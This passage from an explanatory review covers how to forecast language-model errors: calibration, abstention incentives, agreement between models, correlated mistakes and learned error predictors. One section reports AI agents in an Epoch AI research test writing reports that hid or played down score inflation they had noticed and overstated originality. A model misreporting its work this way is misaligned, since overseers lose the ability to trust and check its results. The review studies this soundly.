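| 95% | 40% | 20 | 5.0% | 800 |
| 85% | 70% | 65 | 9.3% | 950 |
| 60% | 90% | 145 | 16.1% | 1,550 |
| 30% | 100% | 215 | 21.5% | 2,150 |

Looking up every dose would cost 1,000, so the cheapest policy, which follows Chow's rule, is to accept the answers given with 95% confidence and look up the rest. But the rule relies on calibration. If only 85% of the answers at "95%" were right, the same policy would accept 60 wrong answers and cost 1,200, more than looking up everything.

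The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used it in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* to measure how much that order worsens when some questions come from a different source. They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from another source, such as news or trivia.

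When Kamath and colleagues used the model's top probability as the score, the model could answer 48% of the questions with 80% accuracy. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%. They then trained a small error predictor on the top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. With the predictor trained only on Wikipedia questions, the model could answer 54% at the same accuracy. This rose slightly, to 56%, when the predictor's training data also included unfamiliar questions from a different source than the unfamiliar questions in the test.

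At 90% accuracy, coverage was 21% with the top probability and 29% with the error predictor, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 67%. The gap is large because some wrong answers scored higher than many right ones, so raising the threshold removes those right answers before it removes the errors. If 5% of the answers with the highest score are wrong, no threshold can bring the risk below 5% without rejecting every answer.

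### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also abstain without an outside threshold, by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks discourage this. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and developers who train for high benchmark scores will tend to produce models that guess.

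Kalai and colleagues want to change how the most influential benchmarks score answers, because they think a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. One way is to announce a confidence target t, then give one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so it scores ten points below a right one, while an abstention scores one point below. This is Chow's rule with the pharmacist's penalties.

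The paper also proves that some errors arise earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the result implies that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Someone with the training data could therefore forecast a minimum error rate without testing the model or looking inside it. The forecast applies to models whose probabilities fit the training text well, and it doesn't cover facts the model could infer from a pattern.

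Replies to the argument about grading have mostly accepted it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, a preference that new benchmark rules would not change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure calibration itself, because training improves whatever developers measure. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt, which customers as well as developers can do without changing the benchmarks or the model.

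There is also some direct evidence that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

An incentive to abstain does not by itself make a model's confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so a model that abstains more often will usually withhold more right answers too.

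### How post-training changes confidence

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which has the model produce answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

Pretrained models tend to be better calibrated than the assistants made from them. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of a model trained by reinforcement learning looked very miscalibrated, although a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was worded.

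One cause may be the reward model, a second network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. The paper also cites evidence that an assistant's stated confidence is better calibrated than its output probabilities. But stated confidence is also biased, as assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

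Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, go through a further kind of reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the resulting models are systematically overconfident and that their stated confidence clusters on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. Rescaling can't fix these scores, for the same reason it couldn't fix score A in the table of ten answers.

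Calibration can depend on the kind of post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3 models, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning, partly on the models' own correct solutions, reduced the average calibration error to 3.4 points, with an AUROC of 0.88. Further reinforcement learning left the error at 13.5 points, slightly lower than before, but only because accuracy had risen towards the unchanged level of confidence.

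Reinforcement learning can also reward good calibration. *RL-ARC* adds the Brier score to the reward as a penalty of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty.

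This training works less well if a model almost always states high confidence, because it can't reinforce confidence values that the model never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first fine-tunes the model to use a wide range of values. The method improved the calibration and ranking of the scores across 16 benchmarks.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors a model still made after calibration training had low confidence, so a rule for abstaining at low confidence could catch them. Overconfidence in reasoning models therefore seems to come at least partly from what developers reward. However, these results concern questions whose answers a computer can check, and much of the work people give to models can't be checked that way.

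### Agents that assess their own work

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The probability that the current step is correct would be less meaningful, because many different steps can lead to a solution.

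*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires substantial changes to existing software. For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, and after reading it with instructions to look for bugs. The second copy could read files but couldn't run the tests.

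| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The forecasts were far too high, and they identified failures barely better than guessing would. Reading the finished code didn't help and may have made the forecasts worse, but with 100 tasks the differences are too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence. On one task, the ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a change that failed. The review that looked for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

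Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts cut their calibration error from 42 points to 1, but that does not help to pick out the failures.

Forecasts made during the work were not much better. Confidence fell during the task in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) gives a possible reason, though it studied a different setting, long research tasks on the web. Agents there often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through may concern a search that doesn't affect the final answer.

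Newer models are also overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, lets agents test their work on some cases and then grades it on hidden ones. Each model read the log of its own run and forecast its hidden score. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points for Beam 1.0 and 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The models were told that the hidden cases were different, but where the cases differed by design, they predicted only 27% of the gap between their scores on the two sets.

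An agent's written report is also a kind of self-assessment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

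Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5's report mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out, although the transcripts show that both models had recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Both reports also exaggerated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye do not decide whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and the test covers a single research problem. But anyone using the reports to decide which results to check would have been misled.

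### Errors that a model repeats

A benchmark can show how well a score separates a model's errors from its right answers on tasks with known answers, but the average can hide a whole class of errors that the score misses. For example, a score could rank every arbitrary error below every right answer but do no better than chance at telling consistent errors from right answers. If 42% of the errors were consistent, its AUROC would be 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, the same as the average for semantic entropy. A score with an AUROC of 0.79 could therefore be missing 42% of the errors, though this isn't an estimate of how many errors are consistent.

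Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not designed for consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text or systematic faults of reasoning. Kalai and colleagues give an example. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3, when the correct number is 1. With only two different answers, the semantic entropy can't be higher than ln 2, or about 0.69, which is less than in the pharmacist example. If the model had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero, and a system that abstains when entropy is high would have given the user the wrong answer.

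More samples from the same model won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Asking the model to check its own answer may help, but the same weights produce both the answer and the check. An error predictor trained on checked answers could learn, for example, that the model miscounts letters, if its training data includes letter-counting questions. A different model might also expose the mistake by giving another answer, unless it makes the same mistake.

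## Benchmark experiments on whole datasets: agreement between models

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if two models disagree on 30% of a clinic's messages, their error rates across all the messages must add up to at least 30%. We can know this without labeling any messages. Agreement is less informative, because two models that always agree could both be wrong. To forecast accuracy from agreement, we need to know how different models' mistakes are related.

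### Accuracy on familiar and changed data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on images from the same source as its training data and on images from a changed source. The changes included new photographs collected by the original procedure, artificial fog, and satellite pictures taken in later years. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the changed images against its accuracy on images from the original source, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many of the changes.

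The line fits best after a probit transform (Φ⁻¹), the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point of accuracy is harder to gain.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. Across 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, R² was 0.996. Older methods, such as comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same lines as neural networks. More training data or longer training only moved a model along the line.

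We can forecast a model's accuracy on changed data from its accuracy on familiar data if we know the line that relates the two. But fitting that line requires labels for the changed data, because we have to measure several models' accuracy on it.

### Agreement on the same line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks, from a collection of hundreds, gave the same answer on familiar data and on changed data. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, so did their rates of agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The table shows six of the changes they tested. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

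| Change in the data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Cancer tissue, new hospital | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |
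| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works as follows.

1. Take several models trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to all these figures and fit a line through them.
4. Measure the accuracy of the model of interest on labelled familiar data, and apply the probit transform.
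5. Multiply the result by the slope, add the intercept, and convert back to a percentage.

Suppose a clinic has three models, A, B and C, that sort messages. The figures below are invented.

| Pair | Agreement, old data | Agreement, new data | Old, after probit | New, after probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85% | 67% | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| A and C | 88% | 71% | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 92% | 78% | 1.41 | 0.77 |

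The best-fitting line through these three points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.5. If model A is right on 90% of the old messages, its transformed accuracy is 1.28. The forecast for the new messages is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65, which converts back to an accuracy of about 74%.

The second method, ALine-D, also uses the model's own agreement with the others on the new data. Writing z for a percentage after the probit transform, it sets up one equation for each pair of models:

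average z-accuracy on new data = z-agreement on new data + slope × (average z-accuracy on old data − z-agreement on old data)

The part in brackets is the gap between accuracy and agreement on the familiar data, where both are known. In the equation, the gap on the new data is this gap multiplied by the slope. With at least three models, there are enough equations to solve for each model's accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that fewer than 15 models were often enough, and that these could be copies of one network saved at different points in its training. With saved copies, the average error was 2.2 percentage points on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs.

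Both methods are black-box, but they need several models for the same task, which a customer with access to a single commercial model may not be able to supply.

### Checking the line before using it

A forecaster can calculate R² for agreement without any labels. In the table, this R² is above 0.99 for the first four changes and below 0.5 for the last two, the tissue and wildlife images, where accuracy didn't follow a tight line either. A forecaster who checked it first would have known not to rely on the line for those two.

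The tissue images came from hospitals that prepare and photograph samples differently, and the task was to detect tumours. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Accuracy at familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for predicting which of these models would work at the new one.

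However, a good linear fit for agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. For the new CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, but the line for accuracy was slightly different. For a model with 90% accuracy on the old photographs, the accuracy line gives 76% on the new ones and the agreement line gives 80%. A forecaster without labels can't see that difference. In the clinic example, any set of models would give the same answers in both possible worlds, so the check would have the same result even though the accuracies differ.

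To explain when to expect a line, Miller and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. They proved that accuracies lie close to a line if the data shift in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers and the clouds keep their shape, though their size may change. This is consistent with their results on CIFAR-10, where R² was only 0.44 when they added noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. The proof does not cover changes chosen by someone who knows the models' weaknesses, and accuracies may not lie close to a line under such changes.

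The relationship can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make the models that are most accurate on familiar data the least accurate on changed data.

### Disagreement between two training runs

An earlier, simpler method uses the disagreement rate itself as the estimate of the error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which the two copies disagreed, although the disagreement rate could in principle have been anything from zero to twice the error rate.

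Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two training runs equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the training runs, taken together, are calibrated. For example, suppose 80% of training runs would answer "cat" and 20% "dog" for each image in a group. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A random run is wrong if it answers "cat" for a dog or "dog" for a cat, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

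It is hard to know whether the runs are calibrated on the new data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that checking calibration requires labels, and that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a forecast matters most. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in a different style from the training data. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the rule held roughly for most changes of style but failed for three, including photographs to sketches.

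### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues forecast accuracy using only one model, by counting its confident answers. On labelled familiar data, they set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the share that are right. If a model is right on 80% of familiar questions, the threshold is the confidence that 80% of its answers exceed. If 72% of its answers on new questions exceed that threshold, the forecast accuracy is 72%. The forecast can be correct even if many answers above the threshold are wrong, as long as the same number below it are right.

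Thresholded confidence was off by less than six percentage points on average on most of the benchmarks. Its error rose to between 7 and 18 points when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar category, such as breeds missing from a dog classifier's training data. Disagreement between two training runs had errors of 21 to 30 points on those images. On Amazon product reviews, disagreement was off by 18 points and thresholded confidence by less than two.

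Baek and colleagues compared all three approaches on the changes in the earlier table. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Change in the data | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
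| Cancer tissue, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Where the linear relationship held, ALine-D was only slightly better than thresholded confidence, and on ImageNet it was worse. Its main advantages were better estimates for models with low accuracy, where thresholded confidence tended to be wrong, and a check that can show in advance when a forecast may be unreliable.

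### A cautious bound instead of an estimate

A method for estimating a model's accuracy can have a low average error and still greatly overestimate accuracy on a particular dataset. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. They therefore looked for an upper limit on the model's error rate.

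To find it, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The critic represents a bad case: a way the right answers could look that fits the old evidence but makes the model wrong on many new inputs. The limit is

error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement with critic on new data − disagreement with critic on old data) + sampling allowance

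Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the old data and 25% of the new. The limit is then 10 + 25 − 4 = 31%, plus the allowance. With 10,000 examples from each source and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 2.7 percentage points.

This assumes that the true answers are no worse for the model than the critic's, which unlabelled data can't prove. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to simple combinations of the network's internal features or of its output scores, because an arbitrary function could disagree with the model on every new input and make the limit useless. The version that uses internal features is a white-box method, while the other needs only the model's outputs. The limit held almost every time on a wide range of image benchmarks, and it remained informative even when accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 points.

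### Models fine-tuned from the same network

Baek and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers trained for many rounds on the task itself. Today, developers usually start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and fine-tune it briefly. Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model share most of their weights, so they may also make the same mistakes.

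*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes tests of how different such models need to be. The experiments varied one thing at a time: the random starting weights of a new final layer, the order of the training data, or which tenth of the data each model saw. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% is six percentage points.

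| What varied | Distorted images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Logical relation between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Agreement reliably followed the same line as accuracy only when the models differed in the random starting weights of their final layer. Models that differed in the other two ways agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had fallen, so a forecast based on their agreement would overestimate their accuracy. The paper gives no theory of why the final layer matters so much.

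Combining models fine-tuned from different foundation models, including Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-2, also worked for language tasks. On four sets of reading questions from new sources, ALine-D had errors between 1.6% and 6.3%, compared with 4% to 24% for thresholded confidence. Its errors were larger, at 13% to 18%, for image models tested on a new artistic style.

These results exclude changes with an R² for agreement of 0.95 or less. Thresholded confidence beat ALine-D on 11 of the 12 excluded changes, often by a wide margin. For images with an effect like frosted glass, ALine-D's error was 66% even though R² was 0.93, which most people would consider a good fit. A forecaster should therefore set a strict R² threshold and use another method when the data don't meet it.

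The method also fails for models not fine-tuned for the task. When the same research team gave reading questions directly to saved copies of OLMo-7B, an open language model, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. This limitation is serious because most people now use language models by writing a prompt. The paper leaves long written answers to future work, and it isn't obvious what agreement would mean for them.

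### Language models that make the same mistakes

Suppose a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a drug after several language models have finished training. The models all still give the old dose when asked, so they agree as often as before, but their answers are now wrong.

A forecast based on agreement can still be accurate when models share mistakes. ALine-D accounts for these mistakes using the gap between accuracy and agreement on familiar data. It fails if the models share a larger fraction of their mistakes on the new data than expected from the familiar data, as in the dose example. Simply treating agreement as accuracy fails even when the data hasn't changed.

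*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. One dataset covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and another covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in the first dataset and 60% in the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, the figures would have been 13% and 33%.

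Some of this excess may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whether the cause is the question or a flaw the models share, their agreement misleads a forecaster. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies. Customers can't always tell which models are alike. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

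Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so comparing their raw agreement with that of weaker models would be unfair. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64%. They would make the same mistake on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% in total. If two models with this accuracy actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probabilities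 the models assign to each option instead of only their top answers.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, similarity (κ) rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The cause is unknown. If the trend continues, agreement between the best models will become weaker evidence that they are right.

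Shared mistakes already affect people who use one model to grade another. A grader that would make the same mistake tends to mark the wrong answer as right. The grader Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across nine graders, the scores a grader gave correlated with each model's similarity to it at 0.84 on average, and some of the correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues likewise found that graders overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They recommend checking each combination of grader and model against some known answers.

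Neither team compared the same models on familiar and changed versions of one task, so their results don't show how often shared mistakes would make ALine-D inaccurate. The fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence that this can happen, but they used much smaller models than today's leading ones.

Two measurements from 2026 suggest that the overlap remains large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was about the same after excluding questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events lead every forecaster to make errors. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

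*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote probably explain part of the difference. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not show which model that was without the answer key.

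## Prediction studies: learning from a model's past errors

A record of answers checked against a reliable source can expose mistakes that repeated sampling and voting among models will miss, such as when every language model still gives a drug's old dose. A learned error predictor, also called an assessor, is a second model trained on such records to predict whether the first model will succeed or fail on new questions.

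1. Give the model many questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Describe each question by a list of numbers, called features, such as its length or its topic.
3. Train the error predictor to estimate the probability of a right answer from the features.
4. For each new question, calculate that probability before running the model.

The simplest predictor is a table of past accuracy. In an invented example, the pharmacist's model was right on 380 of 400 questions about adult doses and 70 of 100 about children's doses. The forecast chance of a correct answer to a new question is then 95% if it concerns an adult and 70% if it concerns a child. On a similar mix of questions, this table has an AUROC of 0.72, although it gives every question about children the same score.

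An early forecast avoids running the model on questions it will probably get wrong, and the pharmacist can send those questions elsewhere. It is also safer because a persuasive wrong answer can't influence it. Partly for this reason, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for error predictors, withholds the model's answers from the predictors. This protection is incomplete because the training labels come from earlier tests. If the model behaved differently in those tests than it does in use, the predictor will learn the wrong pattern.

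An alternative that takes fewer resources is to ask the model in advance whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this for 1,140 Python programming tasks with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and every model overestimated its success rate. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict the score that a second model would give their answers. Prediction quality varied widely between datasets, and the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing.

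Records of past errors can also be unreliable, because a model that answers a prompt correctly once may fail it on the next run. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks at prompts that a model has passed in a few runs and investigates whether similarities between prompts can be used to identify which ones the model is most likely to fail in further runs.

### Predicting errors from a question's text

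Many error predictors start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. If a model failed on several questions about contract law, the predictor can then predict a higher chance of failure on the next one, even if the wording is new.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this approach on 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o. They combined four ways of representing text with three simple classifiers, which gave 492 model-predictor pairs. They trained each predictor on some MMLU-Pro questions and tested it on others. Most pairs did about as well as guessing, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7.

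To compare the pairs, they used the predictors for selective prediction and measured coverage at a chosen limit on the error rate. A less accurate model can score higher on this measure if its failures are easier to foresee. They gave the example of a self-driving car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. It could be safer than a car that is better on average but fails at random, because its owner knows when not to use it.

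The best pairs did fairly well with an error limit of 20%, which is unsurprising because the best model was already right on 75% of the questions. Coverage dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were also worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, where the best pairs were not the ones that did best on MMLU-Pro.

These are baseline predictors, so better ones may exist. But an embedding mostly captures a question's topic, and questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite evidence that small changes to a prompt can produce very different results, and that models sometimes fail on easy problems in a subject where they solve hard ones.

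Difficulty is another possible feature. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty b for each question from a large table of results. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). A model with an ability of 1 therefore has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A question has no estimated difficulty until other models have answered it, so the method can't be applied directly to a new question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that what is hard for a model differs systematically from what people find hard, so human ratings of difficulty don't fully solve this problem.

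Other predictors use the model's replies to follow-up questions, or estimate a benchmark score from a description of the task.

### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced a single measure of difficulty with 18 demands. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five concern areas of knowledge such as natural science. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

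Each demand has a written scale from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions for each level. A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. The correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the demand.

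Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, the procedure is:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than natural science.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy on the questions at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

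Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, answered 62% of 3,785 questions correctly, which gave it an estimated ability of 4.3 on this scale. If the test had contained hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3. A model's abilities on the 18 scales therefore depend less than its average score does on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test.

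A forecaster can compare this ability profile with the demands of a new question. If a model's ability in formal science is 2 and the question's demand is 4, the model will probably fail, and the comparison explains why in terms people can understand. This explanation requires no access to the model's internals, but it doesn't show what goes wrong in the computation.

The main prediction results, however, come from an ordinary learned error predictor. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 19 ratings and that model's record of right and wrong answers. A random forest averages many decision trees, each sorting questions through a series of tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success from the question's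 text. The table gives averages over the 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks: AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Familiar tasks: calibration error | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| New tasks: AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New tasks: calibration error | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
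| New benchmarks: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| New benchmarks: calibration error | 3.7 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings identified errors no better than the fine-tuned model, but they were better calibrated and took only four seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, the predictor that used embeddings did no better than guessing. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, which means it tended to give higher scores to the questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

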